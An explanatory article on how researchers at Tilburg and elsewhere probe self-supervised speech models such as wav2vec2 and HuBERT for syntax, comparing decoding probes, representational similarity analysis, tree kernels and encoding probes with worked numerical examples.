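# Grzegorz Chrupała and Gaofei Shen on syntax and tone in self-supervised speech models

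## The researchers, the speech models and how a probe works

Grzegorz Chrupała and Gaofei Shen are computational linguists at Tilburg University in the Netherlands who study what neural networks learn about language from recorded speech. Their work centres on self-supervised speech models, which are networks that train on untranscribed audio by predicting or identifying hidden stretches of the signal. These networks are given no text and no information about where words begin and end or what subjects and verbs are. Chrupała and Shen study whether the networks still come to represent sentence structure and lexical tone, and how researchers can tell. Lexical tone is the pitch pattern that distinguishes words such as mā ("mother") and mǎ ("horse") in Mandarin.

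Chrupała is an associate professor and, according to InDeep's *Members* page, co-organised the first three editions of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. Afra Alishahi, his colleague at Tilburg and a co-author throughout, models how people acquire language. Arianna Bisazza of the University of Groningen has a background in machine translation. Shen joined as a doctoral student with a first degree in linguistics and a master's in voice technology. InDeep's *PhD Students* page lists his project as "Analysis and control techniques for spoken language applications". Michaela Watkins of the University of Amsterdam co-wrote the tone study.

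InDeep, which funded the work, is a Dutch consortium for interpreting deep learning models of text and sound. The Dutch research council NWO gave it 2 million euros for mid-2021 to mid-2026, and InterpretingDL's *InDeep* page lists companies such as the telecom operator KPN as partners. Much of the research InDeep was set up to do is applied, such as adapting speech recognition to non-standard accents, but the syntax and tone papers are part of its basic research.

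The papers justify probing partly on engineering grounds. In *Wave to Syntax*, the study of sentence structure, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) say that knowing what a model encodes is crucial for debugging and improving it, since standard evaluations measure performance without explaining particular failures. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) add that someone may need to know, for privacy reasons, whether a model stores speakers' identities. Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) give a more linguistic reason in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*. They point out that pitch and stress are a large part of what distinguishes speech from text, while most earlier work on the sound system had looked at vowels and consonants.

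Chrupała made the case for working on speech, which is much harder to handle than text, in *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023). He argued that his field, natural language processing, had mistaken text, a derivative of language, for language itself. Children learn to talk in a few years with hardly any explicit teaching, but need hundreds of hours of instruction to read and write. Many languages have no standard written form, and writing drops most of what intonation, rhythm, tempo and loudness convey. Chrupała also counted paper titles in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found that fewer than 6% in each year since 2010 contained "speech", "spoken" or "audio". A title count is crude, and speech researchers mostly publish elsewhere, though Chrupała sees that separation as part of the problem. He calls the piece subjective and admits that its short format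 left some claims less hedged than they should be.

The same essay explains that speech is hard because text comes with its words already separated, while finding words in audio remains an unsolved research problem. Benchmarks can also fail to measure whatever advantage speech has. In the 2021 ZeroSpeech challenge, text-trained models beat speech models on three of the four measures, and tracking pitch or loudness would do little to raise a system's score on any of the four. Transcription largely preserves syntax, but Mandarin characters do not explicitly mark tone.

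### How wav2vec2 and HuBERT learn from audio

Most of the experiments use the model wav2vec2, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues at Facebook AI introduced in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020). Its input is the raw waveform, 16,000 numbers per second. Seven convolutional layers (the tone paper lists five, but the original specification lists seven) slide short filters along the waveform and turn it into a shorter sequence of vectors, one per time step, or frame. Each vector covers about 25 milliseconds of sound, and a new frame starts every 20 milliseconds.

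A single frame is too short to hold a syllable, so the next part of the network adds context. In the base version, this part is a stack of 12 transformer layers. Each layer recomputes every frame's vector by mixing in information from all the other frames of the utterance. The resulting vectors, with 768 numbers per frame, are the layer's representation of the speech. A larger version has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per frame.

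During pre-training, the stage that uses audio only, the procedure hides about 49% of the frames from the transformer and puts a learned filler vector in their place. The hidden spans last 299 milliseconds on average, long enough to swallow a short word. For each hidden frame the model must then pick out the true segment from 101 candidates: the right one and 100 distractors, which come from other hidden frames of the same utterance. The candidates are quantised versions of the convolutional output, meaning that the model has replaced each vector with the closest match it can build from a limited, learned inventory of sound units. The loss for a hidden frame $t$ is

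$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where $c_t$ is the transformer's output at that frame, $q_t$ the true segment, $\tilde{q}$ runs over all 101 candidates, sim is cosine similarity and $\kappa$ is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss shrinks as the output moves closer to the true segment than to the distractors. A model with no idea, for which all candidates look alike, has a loss of $\log 101$, about 4.6. Since the distractors come from the same recording, recognising the speaker's voice gives little help.

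Grammar might help, though. In their 2023 paper, Shen and colleagues give the example *The authors of the book are French*. If the mask covers *are*, a model that encodes subject-verb agreement can use it to favour *are* over *is*, even though the nearest noun, *book*, is singular. This is a reason to expect some syntax in these models, but it isn't yet evidence of any, because neighbouring sounds or a familiar sequence of words would often narrow the choice just as well.

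HuBERT, introduced by Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), has nearly the same architecture as wav2vec2 but a different training target. Before training, a clustering algorithm (k-means) sorts all frames into 100 groups by their mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a standard compact description of the sound spectrum. Each frame's group number becomes its label, and the network learns to predict the labels of masked frames. In a second round, the algorithm clusters the output of the first network's sixth transformer layer into 500 groups, and training starts over with these better labels. Predicting cluster labels removes the need for wav2vec2's distractors and for the extra loss term that keeps its whole inventory of units in use. The labels are only rough phonetic categories, but Hsu and colleagues hold that their consistency matters more than their accuracy.

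Fine-tuning is further training on a specific task, here mostly transcription. The developers add an output layer that turns each frame's final vector into scores for letters, then continue training on recordings with transcripts. The loss they use, connectionist temporal classification, sums over all the ways of lining up the letters with the frames, so nobody has to mark when each letter occurs. Baevski and colleagues kept the convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning and updated the transformer. A large model pre-trained on 53,000 hours of audio and fine-tuned on ten minutes of transcribed speech got 4.8% of words wrong on clean recordings, with a separate text-trained language model helping to choose the words. The speech model had evidently learned most of what it needed during pre-training. Because a fine-tuned model has also learned from text, it needs to be treated separately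 from a model that has only been pre-trained when the question is what audio alone can teach.

### What a decoding probe does

A decoding probe is a simple model that predicts a linguistic property from another model's representations. One of the properties predicted in the 2023 study is the depth of a sentence's syntax tree, roughly the number of phrases nested inside one another. The researcher first freezes the speech model's weights, then runs recordings through the model and saves the output of one layer. A three-second utterance gives about 150 frames, each a vector of 768 numbers. Utterances differ in length, but a regression needs inputs of a fixed size, so the researcher averages all the frames into a single vector of 768 numbers, a step called mean-pooling. For tone, the average covers one syllable instead of the utterance. Averaging discards the order of the frames, but some information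 about order can survive because the transformer has already mixed context into each frame.

Then comes the fit. For utterance $i$, let $x_i$ be the pooled vector and $y_i$ the tree depth. Ridge regression looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top x_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

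An invented case with one number per utterance instead of 768 shows the mechanics. Three training utterances have the values 1, 2 and 3 at some layer, and trees of depth 6, 8 and 10. With $\alpha = 0$ the best line is depth = 4 + 2x. With $\alpha = 2$ the penalty halves the slope and the line becomes depth = 6 + x. Now bring in three utterances that played no part in the fit, with values 1, 2 and 4 and true depths 6, 9 and 12. The steep line predicts 6, 8 and 12; the shallow one predicts 7, 8 and 10. The usual score is

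$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the mean}}$$

The squared deviations from the mean depth of 9 add up to 18. The steep line's squared errors add up to 1, so its R² is 1 − 1/18, or 0.94. The shallow line's add up to 6, so its R² is 1 − 6/18, or 0.67. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

In this toy case the penalty makes the fit worse because the data contain almost no noise. With 768 inputs, an unpenalised fit tends to pick up chance patterns in the training set, so the researchers try a range of values for $\alpha$ and keep the one that predicts best on parts of the training data held out in turn. The 2023 study fitted its tree-depth probe on 75% of the utterances and scored it on the other 25%. For a category such as tone, a ridge classifier fits one equation per category and picks the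 category with the highest output. Its score is the share of correct answers. The researchers repeat the procedure for every layer to get a curve that shows where in the network the property is easiest to predict.

Keeping the probe linear limits how much it can compute by itself. If a weighted sum is enough to recover tree depth, the representation encodes that information in a fairly accessible form. A linear probe's failure to recover a property is weaker evidence that the property is absent, because a model could store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

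### Why a score needs a baseline

A probe that reaches an R² of 0.5 for tree depth might be picking up only sentence length, since long sentences tend to have deep trees. Part of a score can also come straight from the audio, and part from the probe learning the task from its training examples. To detect that last problem, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which test whether the probe also does well on arbitrary labels. Other comparisons give the probe something simpler than the model's representation, such as a word count or MFCCs. Even a score that beats all of these is a correlation, as Shen and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, citing a review by Yonatan Belinkov. It does not establish that the network uses the information.

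In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, the Tilburg group (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) probed a network that had learned to match spoken captions with images, to find out whether it encoded phonemes, the vowels and consonants that distinguish words. Always guessing the most common phoneme was wrong 89% of the time. A probe using MFCCs made far fewer errors, and one using the network's recurrent layers, which process the sound step by step, made fewer still. However, the group overlooked a further comparison with an untrained control, a network with the same architecture but random weights. Without it, the study couldn't show whether the network would have beaten MFCCs before it had learned anything.

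In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) measured how much this matters. None of the phoneme-classification studies they reviewed, including their own, had reported results for untrained networks. They analysed three networks, both trained and with random weights: a transformer trained to transcribe speech, a recurrent network trained to match speech with images, and a recurrent network of similar design trained to transcribe. For each, they examined single frames and vectors pooled over the utterance.

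They also compared classifiers with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each pair of stimuli, RSA measures how similar the network's vectors are and how similar the stimuli are linguistically. It then correlates the two sets of similarity scores, without predicting labels.

| Method | What it tests | Trained against untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, single frames | Which phoneme is sounding | Clear gap for the transformer, weaker for the recurrent networks |
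| RSA, single frames | Whether frames of the same phoneme have similar vectors | Low correlations, little separation |
| Classifier, pooled | Which phonemes occur in the utterance | Clear gap |
| RSA, pooled | Whether utterances with similar phoneme strings have similar vectors | Clear gap |

The single-frame classifier is the most widely used of these methods, but it gave the most misleading results for the recurrent networks. Phonemes were easy to decode from their upper layers even with random weights. Chrupała and colleagues attributed this to the architecture. A recurrent layer blends each moment with the moments just before it, which can make phonemes easier to separate before any training. A random transformer layer mixes all time steps at once, and decoding accuracy stayed flat across the random transformer's layers. Pooling removed the random recurrent networks' advantage, apparently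 because random activations average out to nearly nothing.

Captions that sound alike may describe similar pictures, so a match between the image-trained network's vectors and the phoneme strings could in principle have come from the pictures. The researchers controlled for visual similarity, and the match in the upper layers remained.

Their advice, which they called tentative, became the group's published standard for this kind of work. They advised researchers to always run the analysis on an untrained network as well, because most scores on such networks were well above zero and some came close to the trained ones. They also advised against relying on one method, because the single-frame classifier alone would have led them to conclude that learning hardly affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes. Finally, they recommended adding pooled representations to the usual frame-by-frame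 analysis, preferably with a plain mean, since a learned weighted average gave more erratic results. All three networks had learned from transcripts or images, so the results don't show how large the untrained baseline would be for wav2vec2, or for syntax or tone.

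## Testing for syntax in whole utterances

Until 2023, researchers mostly probed speech models for speech sounds and speaker characteristics, and looked for syntax in models of written text. In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen and colleagues looked for syntax in speech models, using two probes that each take in a whole utterance.

Chrupała and Shen used 24,592 utterances from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, and 27,496 from SpokenCOCO, in which people read captions of photographs aloud. A parser produced a phrase-structure tree for each transcript, and only the probes used these trees.

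The researchers tested the base and large versions of wav2vec2, HuBERT, and two models trained with pictures. FaST-VGS was trained to match spoken captions with images, and FaST-VGS+ was also trained to predict masked audio. For reference, they probed BERT, a text model trained to predict hidden words. BERT receives words as text, so its scores suggest what a network can represent without first having to identify words in audio.

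### Predicting the depth of a tree

The TreeDepth probe uses ridge regression to predict the maximum depth of an utterance's parse tree from the utterance's mean-pooled vector. *The dog that chased the cat barked* has a deeper tree than *The dog barked* because its subject contains a clause.

Shen and colleagues compared the speech models with two baselines. One predicts tree depth from the number of words alone. The other uses a bag of words, which records the words in the sentence but not their order. This second baseline is harder to beat than it may seem, since words like *which*, *because* and *that* often introduce a clause, and a regression can predict a deeper tree from their presence without using the sentence's structure.

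Depth is also a crude summary of a sentence, because trees of very different shapes can be equally deep. The second probe, TreeKernel, uses the whole tree.

### Comparing whole trees

A regression predicts numbers, so it can't directly predict a tree. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, avoided this problem by using RSA, which correlates two sets of similarity scores and so works on trees as well as vectors. In an example from their slides, one measure gives three pairs of captions similarities of 7, 8 and 3, and another gives the same pairs 6.2, 9 and 4.5. The correlation between the two lists is 0.89.

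For trees, they took the similarity measure from Michael Collins and Nigel Duffy. It counts the fragments that two trees share. Chrupała and Alishahi first replace every word with the same symbol, X, so that two trees can't look alike just because the sentences have words in common. The kernel then compares every node of one tree with every node of the other:

$$K(T_1,T_2)=\sum_{n_1 \in T_1}\sum_{n_2 \in T_2} C(n_1,n_2)$$

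If the two nodes branch differently, $C$ is 0. If both are the same word-class tag, such as D for determiner, with X below it, $C$ is $\lambda$. If both are larger phrases that branch in the same way, then

$$C(n_1,n_2)=\lambda\prod_j \bigl(1+C(\text{child}_j(n_1),\text{child}_j(n_2))\bigr)$$

The constant $\lambda$ discounts large fragments. At $\lambda = 1/2$, a shared fragment with one branching counts as 1/2, and a shared fragment with three counts as 1/8.

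The tree for *the dog barked* is S(NP(D N) VP(V)), and the tree for *the dog chased the cat* is S(NP(D N) VP(V NP(D N))). Each tag has an X below it. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the sum is as follows.

| Node | Value of C for a matching pair | Matching pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| N | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| V | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| NP | 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125 | 2 | 2.25 |
| VP | 0, since only one VP has an object | 0 | 0 |
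| S | 0.5 × (1 + 1.125) × (1 + 0) = 1.0625 | 1 | 1.0625 |

The total is 5.8125. Larger trees have more fragments to share, so the kernel has to be normalised by dividing it by the square root of the product of each tree's kernel with itself. These self-kernels are 5.234 for the short sentence and 13.350 for the long one, which gives a similarity of about 0.70, on a scale where two identical trees would score 1.

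Plain RSA would compare these tree similarities with similarities between the speech model's vectors, giving equal weight to everything in the vectors, including the speaker's voice and the topic. Chrupała and Alishahi therefore added a trained step. They set aside a group of anchor sentences (200 in the speech study) and measured how similar each remaining sentence was to every anchor, once by comparing vectors and once by comparing trees. They then trained a ridge regression to predict a sentence's tree similarities from its vector similarities. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual tree similarities on sentences not used in training.

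Removing the words from the syntax trees doesn't remove information about vocabulary from the model representations they are compared with. In the 2019 experiments on text, BERT scored 0.70 with this method, but a bag of words scored 0.50 and a BERT with random weights scored 0.53, so most of the trained model's score could be reached without learning any syntax.

### What the 2023 study found

With both probes, syntax was easiest to recover from the middle layers. Scores then fell towards the last layer in models that had only been pre-trained. The fall was smaller in models fine-tuned for transcription, and there was none in FaST-VGS.

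The training objectives are a reasonable explanation for this. The last layer of a pre-trained wav2vec2 has to pick out the right slice of sound, and sentence structure is of little direct use for that. A model that has to output letters or find the matching picture is more likely to benefit from keeping information about words and their combinations up to its last layer.

The speech models mostly scored below BERT. The paper's most important qualification is that most of the syntax it found was entangled with vocabulary, which Shen and colleagues inferred from the bag-of-words baseline. A speech model that recognises words could score well on both probes while representing little about how the words combine, and neither probe measures how much each contributes to the score. In 2026, Shen and colleagues returned to the problem with an encoding probe, which reverses the direction of prediction.

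Their claim that larger models encode syntax more explicitly is weaker. The large wav2vec2 was also fine-tuned on more data than the base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. The paper also reports no untrained control, although the group recommended one in 2020. BERT scored 0.53 with random weights, which shows why such a control matters, but the figure may not carry over to speech, because a random text model still receives a distinct input for every word, while a random speech model receives only sound. All the recordings were of English read aloud, so they had few of the false starts and interruptions of conversation.

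Shah, Singla and colleagues (2021) had reported a conflicting result in *What all do audio transformer models hear?* They also predicted tree depth on LibriSpeech, but they got better results from speech models than from BERT, and their best wav2vec2 layer was the last one. They describe separate training and test sets for the probe, so nothing in their description suggests that they tested it on sentences used to train it. Later studies support Shen and colleagues on the last layer and, with more limited evidence, on the comparison with text models.

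### French conversation, with an untrained control

In *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?*, Dugonjić, Pupier and colleagues (2024) filled two of the gaps. They used mostly spontaneous speech to probe a 24-layer wav2vec2 model pre-trained on 7,000 hours of French, and ran the same tests on a copy with random weights.

Their probes work on single words. The researchers used automatically aligned timecodes to average the frames within each word. A linear classifier then predicted either the word's part of speech or the position of its head, the word it depends on grammatically. If the head is three words later, the correct label is +3.

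Part-of-speech accuracy rose from 36.8% in the first layer to 65.5% in layer 15, compared with about 24% for the random network. Head-position accuracy peaked at 52% in layer 14, compared with about 35% for the random network, and fell back to the random network's level by the last layers. So the middle-layer peak isn't limited to English or to read speech, and training accounts for a good part of the score.

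The syntax the probe found was mostly local, however. The probe did best when a word's head was the next or previous word, or when the word was the root of the sentence and had no head. It found some longer links, but much less reliably.

### Telling a tree from a row of words

A preference for neighbouring words is a problem for this kind of test because many grammatical links join neighbours. In *the dog chased the cat*, the links are *the–dog*, *dog–chased*, *the–cat* and *chased–cat*. Someone who knew no grammar and joined each word to the next would get three of the four right.

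Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran into this problem with a structural probe, a method that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had devised for text models. The probe looks for a linear projection $B$ in which the distance between two word vectors matches the number of links $d_{ij}$ between the words in the tree:

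$$\lVert (h_i - h_j)B \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

In the example above, *dog* and *cat* are two links apart because both attach to *chased*, so the squared distance between their projected vectors should be 2.

On synthesised English sentences, the distances recovered from the base version of wav2vec2 correlated at 0.76 with the true distances. Two text models, Pythia and Llama 2, reached 0.81 and 0.82. Control versions of wav2vec2 trained on music, environmental sounds or French also scored fairly high, so Orhan and colleagues compared each model's distances with a plain chain of neighbouring words as well as with the real tree. The control models' distances matched the chain about as well as the tree. Only models trained on English speech matched the tree better than the chain.

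This result is better evidence of syntax than a high score on tree depth. It also shows that training on speech in general isn't enough, since the French-trained model had plenty of it. But word order accounts for part of the 0.76, so wav2vec2 is probably further from encoding the full tree than the figure suggests.

### When syntax appears during training

Shen also co-authored *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), which followed models through pre-training. The researchers trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch: two of wav2vec2, two of HuBERT's first training round and two of its second. The models in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers tested for nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax, on recordings of a single speaker reading audiobooks.

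In wav2vec2 and first-round HuBERT, information about words and syntax peaked mostly in layer 7 of 12 and dropped off at the end. In second-round HuBERT, information about phones, syllables and word forms stayed strong into the last layers, but information about syntax still peaked earlier and then declined. The late layers probably retain more linguistic information because the model's training targets came from a middle layer of first-round HuBERT.

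The Dutch wav2vec2 learned syntax last. The researchers compared it with a control wav2vec2 trained on 900 hours of non-speech recordings. It overtook the control on most linguistic measures after about 10,000 training steps, but took about 25,000 steps for parts of speech and about 50,000 for the links between words. Between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, only scores on the structural probe for those links kept improving consistently. Orhan and colleagues also found that English wav2vec2 models learned syntax after phonemes, and they estimate that their models needed 100 to 10,000 times as much input as a child.

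The order would make sense if a model had to tell words apart before it could learn how they combine. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and note that testing it would take an intervention, such as suppressing word forms during training to see whether syntax still emerges. Alternatively, they suggest, models may start to use context beyond the single word only late in training.

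There are two reasons for some caution about the Dutch scores. The "true" trees came from an automatic parser with a reported accuracy of 88% on grammatical links, so some of the apparent errors may be the parser's. Also, layer 6 of first-round HuBERT scored no better on syntax than the non-speech model, although that layer provided useful targets for the second round.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical pairs

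In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe could tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. They synthesised 116,300 pairs of English sentences, 67,000 testing grammar and 49,300 testing everyday knowledge. One grammar pair is *The hospital appreciates Claire* and *The hospitals appreciates Claire*. In one knowledge pair, one sentence has a kettle used for boiling and the other has a hammer used for boiling.

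They ran the sentences through 16 speech models, averaged the frames of each sentence at every layer, and trained a logistic regression to label the sentence as acceptable or not. Guessing would be right half the time. The self-supervised models reached the following accuracies at their best layers:

| Type of contrast | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Syntax, and grammar that depends on meaning | Above 90% |
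| Word forms, such as subject-verb agreement | 80–90% |
| Everyday knowledge | Around 60% |

The self-supervised models did better than encoders trained for transcription, even though they were trained without text. Their accuracy dropped sharply in the last few layers, while that of the transcription encoders held steady or kept improving. Shen and colleagues had found the same contrast between pre-trained and fine-tuned models with tree depth.

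He and colleagues argue that because the two sentences of a pair are nearly identical, the probe has to rely on the grammatical rule. That argument works well when a text model assigns its own probabilities to the two sentences without being trained on the answers, but it is weaker for a trained probe. One of their syntax pairs contrasts *Mark figured out that most governments appreciate Steve* with the same sentence using *who* instead of *that*. If *who* marks the bad sentence throughout a task, a probe trained on that task only has to detect *who*. Subject-verb agreement is harder to solve this way, since a plural noun is fine with a plural verb, and accuracy there was lower. The scores above 90% may therefore depend heavily on word recognition, which is a version of the vocabulary problem from the 2023 study.

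He and colleagues also probed single moments around the word that distinguishes the two sentences. In the self-supervised models, accuracy on syntax was highest about half a second before that word began. Each frame already contains information from later in the recording, so the early peak need not mean that the models anticipated the word. He and colleagues warn that the result shows only where the information is. They also used a single synthetic voice, so the study can't show how well the models handle different speakers or noise.

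### Using the middle layers in a parser

If syntax is most accessible in the middle of the network, a parser might do just as well without the upper layers. Kabra, Lecouteux and Coavoux (2026) tested this in *When Can You Prune Your Network?*, citing the 2023 study and the French one as their reason. Their system turns recorded speech into a transcript and a dependency tree. They ran it with all the layers of the speech encoder and then without the upper ones, choosing the cut-off that worked best on development data.

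Each score below is the percentage of words attached to the right head with the right grammatical label. The last column shows the scores for a text parser given the correct transcript.

| Language | Layers kept | All layers | Upper layers removed | Text parser, correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) | 21 of 24 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 83.9 |
| Slovenian | 18 of 24 | 38.9 | 40.7 | 71.3 |
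| French | 11 of 16 | 53.3 | 54.2 | 71.9 |

Removing the layers cut the number of parameters by 12 to 24% and made training 5 to 9% faster, with almost no loss of accuracy. The upper layers evidently contribute little to parsing. But the best cut-offs were well above the middle of the network, and the one for Naija removed only three layers. Kabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder together with the parser, which lets the remaining layers adapt to the task. The result is useful for building speech parsers, but it is only indirect evidence of which layers encode syntax after pre-training alone.

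## Reconstructing representations to separate syntax from vocabulary

The 2023 study left open how much of the apparent syntax in speech models was vocabulary. Comparing layers doesn't answer this question, because de Heer Kloots and colleagues found that information about words and about syntax peaks in the same layer of wav2vec2. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), Shen and colleagues argue that decoding probes are poorly suited to the question and propose the encoding probe instead.

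### What decoding scores leave open

One problem is that the scores for different properties have no common scale. At the best layer for each property, linear probes on single frames of wav2vec2-base identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each speaker) and the phone, or speech sound, with 70.3%. A high score shows only that the information is available. The two tasks also differ in difficulty and in how many possible answers they have, so the higher score for speakers doesn't show that voices take up more of the representation than speech sounds do.

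The other problem, which had already complicated the 2023 results, is that words and grammatical categories are correlated. Many words almost always belong to one category, so a probe that predicts categories may be recognising words instead.

### How the encoding probe works

An encoding probe predicts the model's activations from known properties of the speech. Neuroscientists use the same approach to predict brain activity from features of what a person hears or reads.

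The researcher first describes each frame by a long list of numbers, which covers features such as the speaker, the speech sound and the grammatical category of the word. A ridge regression then learns to predict all 768 activations of one layer from that list. Next, the researcher removes one set of features, fits the regression again and compares the errors on held-out frames. The measure of error is the unexplained variance:

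$$\mathrm{UV} = 1 - R^2$$

If removing the syntax features raises UV, those features explain variance that the others cannot. Each rise is a share of the same total variance, so researchers can compare different sets of features.

A property can be easy to decode and still add nothing. Suppose, for example, that a layer has a single activation and each of four words has two frames.

| Word | Category | Activation in the two frames |
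|---|---|---|
| dog | noun | 0 and 2 |
| cat | noun | 2 and 4 |
| sings | verb | 6 and 8 |
| runs | verb | 8 and 10 |

A decoding probe can identify the category every time, since all the nouns are below 5 and all the verbs are above it. It can identify the word at most 75% of the time, because a 2 may be *dog* or *cat* and an 8 may be *sings* or *runs*. By these scores, the layer encodes category better than it encodes words.

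In the reverse direction, the mean activation is 5 and the squared deviations from it add up to 88, so UV is the sum of squared errors divided by 88. For simplicity, the probe here has no penalty and no separate test set.

| Features given to the probe | Predicted activations | Squared errors | UV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and category | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 8 | 0.09 |
| Word only | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 8 | 0.09 |
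| Category only | 2 for nouns, 8 for verbs | 16 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 5 | 88 | 1.00 |

The error doubles when the word is removed but doesn't change when the category is removed. The category can be decoded perfectly here, but only because the word determines it.

The example also shows what the method misses. Category alone explains 82% of the variance, yet its measured contribution is zero, because the word explains the same 82%. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025), which predicts brain activity from features of speech, calculates this overlap separately:

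$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A,B}$$

With the numbers above, that is 0.82 + 0.91 − 0.91 = 0.82. A small rise in UV therefore means that a feature explains little that the others don't, though it may still overlap with them a great deal.

### Syntax adds something that word vectors don't

Shen and colleagues took up to 15 random frames from each utterance in 100 hours of LibriSpeech and left out silent ones, which gave them about 230,000 frames. They fitted the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. For BERT, they used about 180,000 words and word pieces from the transcripts.

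An automatic parser supplied the syntax features: each word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to its head, its depth in the tree and the depth of the whole tree. The syntax features also included the word's position and the number of words in the utterance. For vocabulary, the researchers used fastText vectors, which are lists of 100 numbers that are similar for words of similar form and meaning. A word has the same fastText vector in every sentence, so the vector contains no information about the surrounding sentence. The full probe also included features for acoustics, speech sounds and the speaker's identity.

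Removing either syntax or vocabulary raised UV in every model they examined, so each explained something the other did not. Vocabulary contributed more than syntax throughout. Both contributed more in BERT than in wav2vec2, and more in wav2vec2 after it was fine-tuned for transcription, although the fine-tuned model's activations were somewhat harder to reconstruct overall. The choice of frames made little difference. With ten other random samples, the 95% confidence intervals for the differences in UV were less than 0.002 wide.

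Shen and colleagues conclude that vocabulary can't account for all of the decodable syntax. Their 2023 claim that *most* of the syntax was entangled with vocabulary could still be true. The two studies also measured different things. The earlier one averaged whole utterances and looked for the depth and shape of syntax trees, while the later one used single frames and mainly described the word being spoken.

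The pattern was similar in the base and large versions of both wav2vec2 and HuBERT, except in the last three layers of wav2vec2 and the first six of HuBERT. Fine-tuning for transcription had the same effect in the large models.

### A model trained to recognise speakers

The same paper has a more striking example of features that can be decoded from a model's activations but contribute little to them. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec2 to identify speakers and then tried to reconstruct its activations. In the top layers, removing the speaker's identity from the features pushed UV close to 1, while removing the phonetic features hardly changed it. Yet a decoding probe could still recognise speech sounds from those layers well above chance. In the model fine-tuned for transcription, the speaker was decodable but contributed very little.

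The method also resolves the comparison that the decoding scores did not settle. In every layer of ordinary wav2vec2-base, phonetic features contributed more than speaker identity, despite the 94.5% decoding score for speakers.

The speaker-trained model is an extreme case, however, because the researchers fine-tuned it on the same 100 hours of speech they used for probing. It had already learned to produce the speaker labels given to the probe. A publicly available speaker-identification model, trained on different recordings, gave results much like those of ordinary wav2vec2.

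### How well the syntax result holds up

Removing a set of features leaves the regression with fewer inputs, which could raise UV by itself. To check this, Shen and colleagues shuffled a feature set across frames instead of removing it, so the regression had the same number of inputs but the shuffled ones no longer matched the speech. The results were nearly identical. They ran this check only for the speaker experiment, with two models and one random seed, so it supports the method more than the syntax result.

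A second check weakens the ranking of vocabulary above syntax. The vocabulary set has 100 numbers per word, and a larger set has more chances to explain variance. When the researchers compressed the fastText vectors to 25 numbers, the vectors kept about 57% of their contribution in wav2vec2-base, and at 10 numbers about 29%. Compression also discards information about the words, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the set's size from that of its content. Still, the finding that vocabulary contributes more depends partly on how many numbers describe each word. Shen and colleagues therefore emphasise comparisons of the same features across models, which are safer.

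The claim that syntax contributes independently has a different weakness, because fastText vectors don't fully represent vocabulary. A linear classifier could predict a word's part of speech from its fastText vector only 62.8% of the time. A label such as "determiner" may therefore help the probe simply by adding information about the word that the vector lacks. A stricter test would give the probe a separate label for each distinct word. Part of speech could then contribute only where it depends on context, as when *run* is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

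The syntax set also includes word position and utterance length, which are hardly syntax. The fastText vectors explain about 1% of the variance in either, so if wav2vec2 encodes how far into an utterance a frame is, the analysis attributes that information to the syntax set. Shen and colleagues removed the syntax features only as a block, so it is unclear how much the grammatical ones contributed. Position also affects structural probes. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that such probes on text models missed the link between a subject and its verb much more often when a few adverbs separated them.

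Other limits could make syntax look weaker than it is. The probe reconstructs each frame mostly from the properties of one word, so it may miss structure that spans a sentence. Like the linear decoding probes, it also misses nonlinear relationships.

### Other ways to control for correlated features

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) had dealt with correlated features without reversing the probe. Their method, *conditional probing*, trains one decoding probe on a baseline, such as the word's context-free vector, and another on the baseline together with the model's representation. The difference between the two scores shows what the representation adds. In RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself faded, while the rest persisted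 into deeper layers. The method tests more directly whether a model has information about grammar beyond vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how much of the representation that information accounts for.

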